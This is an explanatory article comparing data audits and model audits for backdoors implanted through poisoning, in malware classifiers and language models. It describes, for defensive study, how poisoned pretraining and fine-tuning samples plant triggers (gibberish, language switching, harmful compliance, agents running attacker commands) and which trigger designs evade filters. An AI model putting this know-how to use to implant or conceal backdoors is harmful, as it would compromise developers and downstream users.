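# Auditing training data versus auditing trained weights for implanted behaviors

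## What the two audits examine

A machine-learning model's behavior comes from its training data, which its developers seldom write themselves. Antivirus companies train on files that the public uploads. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, train on text copied from the web. Anyone who can add material to those sources can try to influence the resulting model. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls this poisoning, its term for any attack during the training stage.

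Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. A *backdoor* is harder to notice because the model works normally until a *trigger* (a particular word, phrase, topic or set of values) appears in the input, and then it does what the attacker wanted. Backdoors are one kind of *implanted behavior*, a behavior that someone deliberately put into a model without the developer's knowledge. *Poisoned samples* are the training examples that the attacker added or altered to implant the behavior.

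An investigator who suspects a backdoor can audit the training data or the trained model. A *data audit* looks for poisoned samples, before or after training. If it flags any, the developer usually responds with *sanitization*, which means deleting the flagged samples and training on the rest. A *model audit* involves running the model or reading its internals, which are the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activations (the intermediate values the model computes for a given input). The most ambitious form of model audit is *trigger recovery*, which means finding the input that activates a backdoor without any hint of what that input is.

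### A backdoor in a malware classifier

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how a security company typically builds its classifier. Online threat-intelligence platforms accept files from anyone, attackers included, and label each file by running several antivirus engines on it. The company acquires the labeled files, converts each one into a row of numbers without executing it, and trains a classifier on the resulting table. These numbers, called features, include the file's size and its number of sections. EMBER, the public dataset the experiments used for Windows programs, has 2,351 features per file and 600,000 labeled training files, half benign and half malicious.

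The attacker takes harmless programs, sets a few of their features to chosen values, and uploads them. The antivirus engines correctly label these files benign. This is *clean-label poisoning*, in which every altered sample keeps its correct label. The attacker has little choice about this, since someone else's engines assign the labels. During training, the classifier learns to associate the chosen values with the benign label. After the company deploys the classifier, the attacker gives a piece of malware the same values and releases it.

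Severi and colleagues used a trigger of 8 features and 6,000 poisoned files, 1% of the training set, to bring the classifier's accuracy on triggered malware below 3%, counting only malware that a clean classifier had caught. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average. Those figures assume an attacker who can set any feature at will, but careless edits break real programs. When the researchers used only the 17 features that their tool could change in a Windows file, the same strategy at the same 1% was much weaker, but it still left accuracy on triggered malware at about 56%, a bad result for a malware detector.

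### A backdoor in a language model

A language model goes through two stages of training, and an attacker can tamper with either. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it on a much smaller set of example prompts and answers to make it an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

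*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor implanted during pretraining. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, so a model trained to predict it would learn that gibberish follows the trigger. The researchers mixed these documents into the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and 250 documents were enough to implant the backdoor at every size. They then gave each trained model the openings of documents it had never seen, with and without the trigger at the end. The models produced gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise.

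Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor in fine-tuning, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. In the training set, harmful questions that contained the trigger were paired with harmful answers, and other harmful questions were paired with refusals. The fine-tuned model still refused harmful questions unless the trigger was present. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives a realistic round of later safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

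A poisoned sample in a malware classifier's training data is a real benign program with a correct label, and only its unusual combination of feature values can reveal it. In language-model training, the text has no external labels. The attacker writes both the trigger and the response, so in the simplest attacks both are visible in the poisoned sample. An auditor must still find that sample among billions of tokens.

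### Why accuracy tests miss it

Developers normally check a model on held-out examples, which resemble the training data but were not used in training. A backdoor changes the output only on a small set of inputs that the attacker picks, those containing its trigger, and nobody else knows to include the trigger in a test. By contrast, NIST notes that poisoning meant to degrade a whole model usually shows up in standard performance metrics because the drop is large.

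In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which accuracy on clean test files did not distinguish failed attacks from nearly perfect ones. Using a sample of a later edition of EMBER, they fixed which features made up the trigger, then tried eight ways of choosing the values and two ways of choosing which benign files to poison, always at a 1% poison rate. Depending on those choices, between about 6% and 99% of triggered malware passed as benign, while accuracy on clean test files stayed between 97.6% and 98.0%.

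Language-model benchmarks look slightly more useful. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models and trained clean counterparts on the same data without the poison. The backdoored models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models'. On one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the gap reached up to 10% for backdoors that made the model's tone negative, and the researchers recommend watching for such shifts. But the auditor in their scenario has no clean counterpart to compare against, and a TruthfulQA score alone would probably not raise suspicion.

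### Three rates

Suppose a training set holds 10,000 clean files and 100 poisoned ones, and a data audit flags 200 of the clean files and 80 of the poisoned ones. The audit's *recall*, the share of poisoned files that it flags, is 80/100, or 80%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of clean files that it wrongly flags, is 200/10,000, or 2%. Even at this low rate, most of the 280 flagged files are clean.

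The company deletes all 280, retrains, and adds the trigger to 500 malware files that a clean classifier catches. If the retrained model classifies 150 of them as benign, the *attack success rate* (the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the implanted behavior) is 30%. The company can't predict this rate from the recall figure, so it has to retrain and measure the effect of the 20 remaining samples.

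In a model audit, the same two detection rates are calculated over models. An audit that flags 45 of 50 backdoored models and 10 of 200 clean ones has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. An auditor with one suspect model gets only one verdict, and has to take the rates from a set of test models that may not resemble the one being audited.

Published false-positive rates and attack success rates are easy to misread when comparing studies. Malware researchers also use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of benign files that the classifier calls malicious, and sanitization can raise that rate by deleting good training data. With language models, a high attack success rate can come partly from a model that misbehaves even without the trigger, so the difference between the rates with and without the trigger is a better measure of the backdoor. One of the backdoored 12-billion-parameter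 models of Hughes and colleagues complied with 79% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 45% when it was absent.

### What each audit needs

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) divides a backdoor attack into an injection phase, in which the adversary compromises the model's parameters through training, and an activation phase, in which a triggered input sets off the behavior. A data audit looks for the poisoned samples used in the injection, and a model audit looks for the resulting backdoor. Both audits can be correct and still give different results. The corpus may contain poisoned samples that had almost no effect, as in the weakest of the malware attacks above, or the model may have a backdoor even though the corpus the auditor has is clean.

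Researchers make very different assumptions about what the auditor has access to. The table shows four cases. Two are malware studies, the 2020 paper and *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024). The other two are language-model studies, *ToxScreen* and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a scanner from Microsoft.

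| Auditor assumed by | Full training corpus | Known-clean samples | Weights | Knowledge of the feared behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues, 2020 (data audit) | yes | yes, a small set | yes, trains the model | yes, malware passing as benign |
| Severi and colleagues, 2024 (data audit) | yes | no | yes, trains the model | yes, malware passing as benign |
| Hughes and colleagues (model audit) | no | no | yes | yes |
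| Bullwinkel and colleagues (model audit) | no | no | yes | no |

A data audit requires the corpus that the training run actually used. Known-clean samples also help because they show what normal data looks like. The 2020 paper assumed the auditor would have them, since security companies often have trusted internal sources. By 2024 Severi and colleagues had dropped this assumption, because only an expert can verify that a program is untampered and experts are expensive. Their auditor instead relies on the attacker being unable to change labels. Such an attacker has to hide the poison among the benign files, so the auditor doesn't need to search the malicious half of the data. The auditor must also be able to afford retraining. This is inexpensive for malware classifiers, which are small, but the developer of a large language model would much rather find the poison before pretraining than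 after.

A model audit needs the weights, or at least permission to run the model. It also helps to have a *reference model*, a version of the model that the auditor trusts to be free of the backdoor, and to know what behavior to look for. A reference model lets the auditor search for differences, but one is hard to get for a pretrained model, since somebody would have to train it on data already known to be clean. Knowing the behavior narrows the search. For example, an auditor who suspects that a phrase switches off refusals can try candidate phrases on harmful requests and count the refusals. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't assume that knowledge. They look for general signs that a trigger is at work, using only the model's files and the ability to run it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reads a fine-tuned model's weights without running it.

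### Four adversaries

Which of these things an auditor can get depends mostly on who the attacker is.

An outsider plants web pages or files and waits for a crawler or a threat feed to collect them. This attacker never touches the training run, so the developer still has genuine copies of the corpus and the weights and can audit both. The corpus is also largest in this case, and its sources are the hardest to trace. Planted material can even enter through data the developer generates itself. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers a compromised web page that an AI agent reads while generating demonstrations for another model's fine-tuning. The page poisons the demonstrations, and a data audit that exempted in-house data would miss them.

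A contractor who supplies fine-tuning data has less opportunity to implant a behavior. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes a supplier who contributes a small fraction of the examples but has no control over the model's architecture or training procedure, and no access to the inputs after deployment. Both audits are again possible, and they are easier than against the outsider because the dataset is far smaller, the developer can record who supplied each part, and the model from before fine-tuning can serve as a reference, provided that nobody had already tampered with it.

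The contractor's lack of access after deployment also affects what a model audit should try. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) distinguishes attackers who submit the trigger themselves from those who depend on an unsuspecting user to set it off. A backdoor that depends on a user is most dangerous in a model that can send emails or call other software. Its trigger has to occur in normal use, so searching only for odd strings would miss it.

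An insider who controls training can defeat a data audit. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a person may have deleted the poisoned data before anyone asks to see it. There may also never have been any poisoned data. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker with write access to the parameters, who alters them directly before deployment. Records that the insider cannot reach would make a data audit possible, and the audit might catch a careless insider, but it would not detect changes made directly to the weights. A model audit still applies, provided it uses a copy of the weights that the insider cannot swap for a clean one.

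An auditor has the least to work with when the model comes finished from a supplier. Companies routinely download models from public repositories because training their own costs too much, and Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that one compromised model can therefore affect many downstream users. Nobody outside the supplier holds the training data, so a data audit is impossible. Even if the supplier published a corpus, the auditor would have to trust that the weights came from that corpus alone. A buyer who fine-tunes the model can audit the new examples, but this won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model. *Malice in Agentland* treats a backdoor that may survive clean fine-tuning as a separate threat. The auditor can therefore examine only the model itself, usually without a reference model for comparison. If the supplier offers access only through an online interface, the auditor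 does not get the weights either and can only submit inputs and study the outputs.

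## How few poisoned documents an audit has to catch

No data audit finds everything, so a developer who sanitizes a pretraining corpus needs to know how many poisoned documents the model can tolerate without harm. Until late 2025, researchers usually expressed the attacker's task as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data in a 2024 study. For a model of 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. That is roughly 155,000 documents at 1,680 tokens each, the average length in a later study by Souly and colleagues, and it gives an auditor plenty to find. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 such documents, which total 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the same corpus.

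### Where the figure of 250 comes from

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal because it makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight set-ups, and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

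To measure the gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of each model's continuations of 300 test passages with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. It equals exp(−mean log p), where p is the probability the model gives each token in turn. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 50 tokens. They counted an attack as successful when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the increase at which they judged the text to be noticeably degraded.

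The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter ones, but this did not protect them. At every size, the backdoor appeared after the model had read about the same number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues had expected that larger models might offset the dilution from extra clean data by learning more from each example.

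In their announcement, Souly and colleagues wrote that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". The experiments support this up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. Frontier models are far larger, so applying the number to them assumes it stays constant beyond the range anyone measured. No run used more than about 40 tokens per parameter, so the result also doesn't cover models trained on much more text for their size.

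### Count or percentage

Gibberish is about the simplest behavior an attacker could implant, so Souly and colleagues also tested one in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. To avoid the expense of full training runs, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining. Poisoned samples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data in these continued runs. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, whatever the percentage.

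The researchers also took three checkpoints from different points in Pythia's pretraining and trained each one only on fully poisoned batches. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches, although one had already been trained on about four times as much clean text as another. Four batches of 1,024 samples are about 4,100 samples, many more than 250. Part of the difference probably comes from putting so many poisoned samples in each batch. In other runs, the attack also took more samples when each batch contained more of them, and the researchers suspect that a model needs several separate updates to learn the behavior. An auditor should be wary of applying the figure of 250 to another behavior or another arrangement of the data.

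Attacks on fine-tuning need fewer poisoned samples. When Souly and colleagues implanted compliance with harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned samples required. They repeated the German experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples for all three dataset sizes. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports over 90% success after poisoning 2% of 4,500 refusal examples (90 examples).

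The "near-constant" in the title of the 2025 paper can be made more exact for GPT-3.5-turbo. Souly and colleagues fitted the attack success rate with the equation

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the fine-tuning set and β is the number of poisoned samples. Setting the success rate at 80% and solving for β shows that a hundredfold larger dataset, 100,000 examples instead of 1,000, raises the number required by only about a sixth. The researchers warn that small changes to the data could have produced a different equation, so the exact form deserves little weight. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Across a sixteenfold range of learning rates, the number of samples needed for 80% success went from 90 at the lowest to 20 at the highest. An auditor who estimates a threshold on a small test model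 should therefore copy the developer's training settings as closely as possible.

Some kinds of poisoning do depend on the percentage of the data that is poisoned. This was true of the fine-tuning attack in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), and it is true of general damage to a model. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained matched pairs of poisoned and clean models and found that perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power of the poison rate. They did not measure attack success, so their result does not change the 250-document threshold.

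### A recall target for a filter

Suppose an attacker gets N poisoned documents into a corpus and a filter removes a share r of them. Then N(1 − r) documents survive. If the model can absorb 100 of them without harm, the filter needs N(1 − r) ≤ 100, which gives

r ≥ 1 − 100/N

Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 worked, but they tested no number in between, so the smallest number that works could be anywhere from 101 to 250. The last column of the table shows how much easier the audit's target is to meet if 249 documents are still harmless.

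| Poisoned documents in the corpus | Recall needed if 100 survivors are harmless | Recall needed if 249 survivors are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 0.4% |
| 500 | 80% | 50.2% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 75.1% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.75% |

A mediocre filter would be enough against an attacker who plants the bare minimum. But only the attacker knows N, and one who expects a filter can plant more. The uncertainty about the threshold also matters less as N grows. At 10,000 documents, both columns require a filter that misses at most one document in forty.

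The formula treats recall as exact. With 1,000 planted documents and a filter that catches each one with 90% probability, more than 100 survive almost half the time. A recall of about 92% would make that unlikely if the filter's misses were independent, but they probably aren't. An attacker is likely to write all the documents by the same method, so a filter that misses one may miss most of them. A recall figure averaged over many kinds of poison would hide this, so the auditor needs the recall for each kind and should use the lowest in the formula.

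The formula also assumes that the surviving documents are as potent as the removed ones. Processing the data before training can make them less potent, which helps the defender. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested several kinds of poison by having a model rewrite the web text before training. The rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of the planted claims in another attack kept their meaning. A rewriting step could therefore largely neutralize the behavior that gibberish poison implants, which is the one with the best-measured threshold.

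Ordinary data processing already removes most planted text. Graf and colleagues estimated how much would survive if an attacker posted it in comments on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments also passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus has to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could reach that many.

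A dedicated poison filter would add to this. A filter with recall r multiplies the attacker's work by 1/(1 − r), so one with 99% recall would raise the number of pages needed to about 19 million. Treating recall as a multiplier may be more useful than setting a pass mark for it, since no finite N is the worst case. The 0.13% estimate is rough, however, because it comes from a single open processing pipeline, and Graf and colleagues could not see whether the sites had protections that would have blocked the posts.

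### Whether the backdoor lasts

A backdoor that works at the end of pretraining matters in the finished model only if it survives everything the developer does next. If later training reliably removed it, the share of poisoned documents an audit has to catch would hardly matter.

Souly and colleagues took Pythia models whose German backdoor worked almost every time and continued pretraining them on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been arranged, though three cases were too few to explain the pattern. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took much more training than the last. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, some models also switched to German for phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further training corrected most of these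 mistakes, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. This makes a model audit harder, because similar phrases that set off the backdoor are useful clues to the real trigger.

Clean fine-tuning was more effective. When the researchers put all the poisoned samples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the 100,000 clean examples that followed brought the attack success rate close to zero. They also simulated safety training against the German backdoor by showing the models German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero. But these examples trained directly against the implanted behavior. A developer who doesn't know what that behavior is can do this only by luck, or because safety training covers it anyway.

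That distinction may help explain the older results of Zhang and colleagues. As Souly and colleagues summarize them, backdoors that produced gibberish lasted through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and through DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not last. Safety training works directly on harmful answers and has little to do with gibberish.

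Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behavior through a full training pipeline. Their backdoor makes an agent, a model that issues commands on a user's computer, run a command the attacker chose. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. In all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the finished agent never produced the command. With 2,500 documents, the highest rate was 1.4%.

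The backdoor did survive when poison made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or about 500,000 of Hu and colleagues' shorter documents. The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary string in the user's own request, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string inserted into the prompt. Counting any success in 32 attempts favors the attacker. Single attempts succeeded 50.9% and 1.8% of the time, respectively, and the 1.4% rate for 2,500 documents falls to 0.07% on single attempts.

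Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, citing the 2025 result for simpler behaviors. Their own low-count runs leave open the possibility that lower recall would be enough. A filter would need 99.95% recall to cut 500,000 documents to 250, the next lower number they tried with the same model and trigger. The backdoor may well fail at some much higher number in between, but they didn't test this. Even if the backdoor needs far more than 250 documents, filtering them out isn't easy. Hu and colleagues compared two styles of poisoned document, and the one with fewer features for a filter to recognize was also much stronger.

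Hu and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether the count alone decides success for such a behavior. With the rare trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents produced a success rate of 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model, which had trained on two and a half times as much text. This difference would contradict a constant threshold if it held up across runs, but each figure comes from a single run. When they repeated the 4-billion-parameter run at the 0.1% poison rate, success with the same trigger varied from 3.8% to 20.0%.

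The evidence on model size conflicts. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, success with the ordinary trigger at 0.1% poison rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues implanted a preference, such as favoring one carmaker over another, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and found that it survived clean fine-tuning less well in larger models. Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison shifted the preference by about 19 percentage points at every size. After it, about 40% of that shift remained in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. The difference between the two studies could arise because the preference had no trigger, so ordinary conversations in fine-tuning could weaken it, whereas a backdoor is inactive until its trigger appears. But nobody has tested both behaviors in the same models. For a frontier model,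 it is safer to assume that size doesn't protect against poisoning.

Further training also disables some backdoors implanted during fine-tuning but not others. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean DPO deactivated the backdoor, while in *Thought-Transfer* (2026) an attack on a small reasoning model still succeeded more than half the time after DPO. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an intermediate outcome, in which the model still recognizes the trigger but takes a different action. Outside backdoor research, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models pretrained on favorable text about AI remained better aligned than baseline models after fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. A developer can't assume that a large volume of post-training will erase what a model learned earlier.

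Post-training can even make a backdoor trigger more reliably. In the 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues, the ordinary trigger worked on an average of 30.2% of prompts right after pretraining, and on only 1.3% in one of the three runs. After supervised fine-tuning, the average was 92.0%. The pretrained model could not show the behavior reliably because it had not yet learned the chat format in which an agent receives requests. An auditor who tests only the pretrained model could miss the backdoor, so auditors should test again after fine-tuning.

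## Removing poisoned samples from a malware training set

Recall is easy to measure on malware classifiers. The researcher plants the poison, runs a filter, counts the poisoned samples it removed, and retrains the classifier to see how well the trigger still works. In 2020, Severi and colleagues did this with three filters on the EMBER data. They assumed a defender who knows that the attacker will build the trigger from features that matter to the classifier.

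Because of this, the defender can keep only the 32 most important of EMBER's 2,351 features, score the benign-labeled files on them, delete the files with suspicious scores, and retrain on the rest. The other 2,300 or so features mostly record ordinary differences between programs, which hide the poison. When the researchers ran the best of their filters on the full set of features, they found about 1% of the poisoned files. In the same test, they caught 12.5% of the poisoned PDFs and none of the poisoned Android apps.

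### How the filters score a file

*Spectral signatures* looks for the direction in which the files vary most. Treat each benign-labeled file as a point x with 32 coordinates, and let μ be the average of all the points. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, gives the unit vector v along which the points are most spread out. The file's score is its squared distance from the average in that direction:

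s(x) = ((x − μ) · v)²

If thousands of poisoned files share the same odd values, they may stretch the data in one direction and so get the highest scores. Severi and colleagues deleted the 15% of files that scored highest.

*HDBSCAN* is a clustering algorithm. It groups points that lie in dense regions, and the user doesn't have to say in advance how many groups there are. Files that carry the same trigger ought to form a tight group. The defender measures this with the silhouette score,

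(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a file's average distance to the other files in its cluster and b is its average distance to the files in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the cluster is tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means that it overlaps with its neighbor. The filter then deletes files from each cluster with a probability that depends on the cluster's score. Severi and colleagues set the smallest permitted cluster at 3,000 files, so a trigger planted in fewer files than that could not have formed a cluster of its own.

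*Isolation Forest* measures how easily random cuts separate a file from the others. The algorithm takes a small random subset of the files, picks a feature and a cutting point at random, divides the subset there, and repeats this on each part until the files are alone. An unusual file is usually alone after a few cuts. The algorithm builds many such trees and computes

s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c)

where h(x) is the average number of cuts it took to isolate the file and c is the number to expect for a subset of that size. For subsets of 256 files, a common choice, c is about 10.2. A file that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes 5 cuts scores about 0.71.

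The 6,000 files with identical trigger values can still count as isolated because they make up only 2% of the benign-labeled files. A subset of 256 contains about five of them, and if the trigger's values are rare, one or two cuts can separate those five from everything else.

### What the filters removed

The experiment used 6,000 poisoned files, with triggers made from the 17 features that the researchers could change in a real program. The main classifier was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. The table covers two kinds of trigger. One uses values that seldom occur in the data, and without a filter it got 40.7% of triggered malware past the classifier. The other copies a combination of values that many benign files share, and it got 16.8% past. The random deletion column, which is not in the original paper, gives the expected recall from deleting the same number of benign-labeled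 files at random.

| Trigger | Filter | Poisoned files removed | "Goodware" removed | Recall | Recall of random deletion | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 16.0% | 15.0% | 28.8% |
| Rare values | HDBSCAN | 3,825 | 102,251 | 63.8% | 34.1% | 25.8% |
| Rare values | Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 100% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
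| Common benign values | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 5.5% | 15.0% | 20.7% |
| Common benign values | HDBSCAN | 1,607 | 115,282 | 26.8% | 38.4% | 15.7% |
| Common benign values | Isolation Forest | 204 | 8,927 | 3.4% | 3.0% | 16.3% |

The paper's heading "Goodware Removed" doesn't make clear whether those counts include the poisoned files, which are also benign programs. They probably do, because the spectral filter always deletes 15% of the benign-labeled files (45,000 of 300,000), and the count is 45,000 whether the filter caught 328 poisoned files or 962.

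On that reading, Isolation Forest removed 11,184 files when the trigger had rare values, 6,000 of them poisoned and 5,184 clean. Its recall was 100%, and its precision, the share of removed files that were poisoned, was 54%. If the 11,184 files were all clean and the 6,000 poisoned files were removed in addition to them, the precision was 35%. Either way, the defender lost less than 4% of the clean benign files and the backdoor practically disappeared.

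Against the trigger made of common values, the same filter had a recall of 3.4% and a precision of about 2.3% (2.2% on the other reading). This was little better than chance. Isolation Forest caught 204 poisoned files, while deleting 8,927 benign-labeled files at random would have caught about 179, since 2% of them were poisoned. HDBSCAN did worse than chance on the same trigger. Large sets of benign programs contain many dense groups, and Severi and colleagues point out that these are hard to distinguish from a group that an attacker created.

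Spectral signatures, applied to file features, did no better than chance on either trigger. The method comes from image recognition, where it runs on the values inside a neural network. Severi and colleagues later ran it on the internal values of a small network that classifies internet traffic, and it again did no better than chance. With 714 poisoned samples, 0.5% of the training set, deleting the 1,000 most suspicious samples removed 4.8 poisoned ones on average, while random deletion would have removed about five. Activation clustering, which also uses a network's internal values, found none of the poison in the same setting.

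Attack success after retraining is a less reliable measure of how well a filter works than recall, the share of poisoned files it removes. In the 2020 experiments on a neural network trained on EMBER, HDBSCAN removed about half of the rare-value poison, yet attack success rose from 59% to 65%. The filter had also deleted 46% of the benign-labeled files, so poison still made up 1.8% of those that remained, down from 2%. When the trigger had common values, attack success on the same network fell from 15% to 3% after filtering with spectral signatures, even though the filter removed only 904 of the 6,000 poisoned files, about as many as random deletion would. The drop probably came from the loss of clean data or from variation between training runs.

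Inspecting the files one at a time wouldn't have identified the poisoned samples. Severi and colleagues added triggers to a sample of benign programs and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. All the programs they managed to modify kept their benign verdict. Scans with two commercial antivirus products also gave no reason to change the labels.

### Triggers that are strong and well hidden

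The 2020 results suggest that attackers face a trade-off, since the trigger that escaped the filters was also much weaker than the other. Utomo and colleagues tested this trade-off by measuring each trigger's success in a LightGBM classifier trained without filtering and plotting it against Isolation Forest's recall on the same poison. They used EMBER 2018 and the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER 2024, poisoned 1% of the training set, and again ran the filter on 32 features. They set Isolation Forest to flag 2% of the files, so random flagging would have a recall of about 2%.

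The figures below are averages of three runs. In all of them the attacker planted the trigger in benign files that already resembled malware.

| Trigger values | EMBER 2018: attack success | EMBER 2018: recall | EMBER 2024: attack success | EMBER 2024: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Unusual but not rare | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
| A combination common in benign files | 86.9% | 0.0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |

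The attack in the last row chose trigger values by the same method as the well-hidden trigger of 2020. Isolation Forest still couldn't detect the trigger, but this time the trigger worked on most of the malware that carried it. Much of the gain came from the choice of benign files in which to plant it. When Utomo and colleagues chose those files at random, the trigger succeeded 46.9% of the time on EMBER 2018 and only 7.2% on EMBER 2024.

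Spectral signatures had the same weakness as Isolation Forest. Across the two datasets, their recall was 59% to 98% for the two most conspicuous triggers but only 1% to 10% for two subtler ones, including the one in the middle row. HDBSCAN did better on the subtle pair, with a recall of 27% to 44%, but Utomo and colleagues don't report how many clean files it deleted, and in 2020 it deleted about a third of them. Spectral signatures did far better on conspicuous triggers than in 2020. This may be partly because Utomo and colleagues first put all features on a common scale. Without that step, a feature with very large values, such as file size in bytes, can determine the direction of greatest spread by itself.

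These experiments altered rows of numbers rather than actual programs, so some of the triggers might be hard to build into working files. Even so, a filter's success against rare values gives an auditor little assurance, because a company that tested its filter only on the rare-value trigger would measure 100% recall and might then miss every poisoned file in an attack that works almost as well.

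### Building up a clean set

In 2024, Severi and colleagues proposed a filter that retrains the classifier repeatedly. On malware, it works as follows.

1. Train a decision tree on the data and keep the 16 features that contribute most to its decisions.
2. Cluster the benign-labeled files on those features with OPTICS, an algorithm similar to HDBSCAN that copes well with clusters of different densities.
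3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean. Add all the malicious files to it and train a classifier on the result.
4. Compute the classifier's average loss on each remaining cluster. Loss measures error, and it is highest where the classifier is confident and wrong.
5. Move the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss into the clean set, retrain, and score the remaining clusters again.
6. Stop when the clean set holds 80% of the clusters. Discard the others and train the final classifier.

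An attacker who wants to stay hidden plants few files, so the poison should be in small clusters. A classifier that has never seen the trigger should also have a high loss on those clusters, so they would be among the last added. Severi and colleagues first tried training a separate model for each cluster, which often identified the poison but required more than 1,000 models in some experiments. Adding 5% at a time instead takes about 16 rounds.

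They also tried a second rule, which compares the loss on each cluster before and after the classifier trains on it, and discards clusters where the drop is more than two standard deviations larger than usual. Poisoned files resemble each other more than they resemble anything else, so training on clean clusters hardly lowers the loss on them, but training on the poisoned cluster lowers it sharply.

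The next table shows how the second rule performed on a LightGBM classifier trained on 60,000 EMBER files. In 2020, Isolation Forest caught triggers like the conspicuous ones in the table but missed triggers like the blending one.

| Poison rate | Conspicuous triggers: attack success before | After | Blending trigger: attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.5% | 5.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
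| 1% | 34.3% | 6.5% | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 59.4% | 6.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 98.7% | 7.0% | 49.0% | 1.5% |

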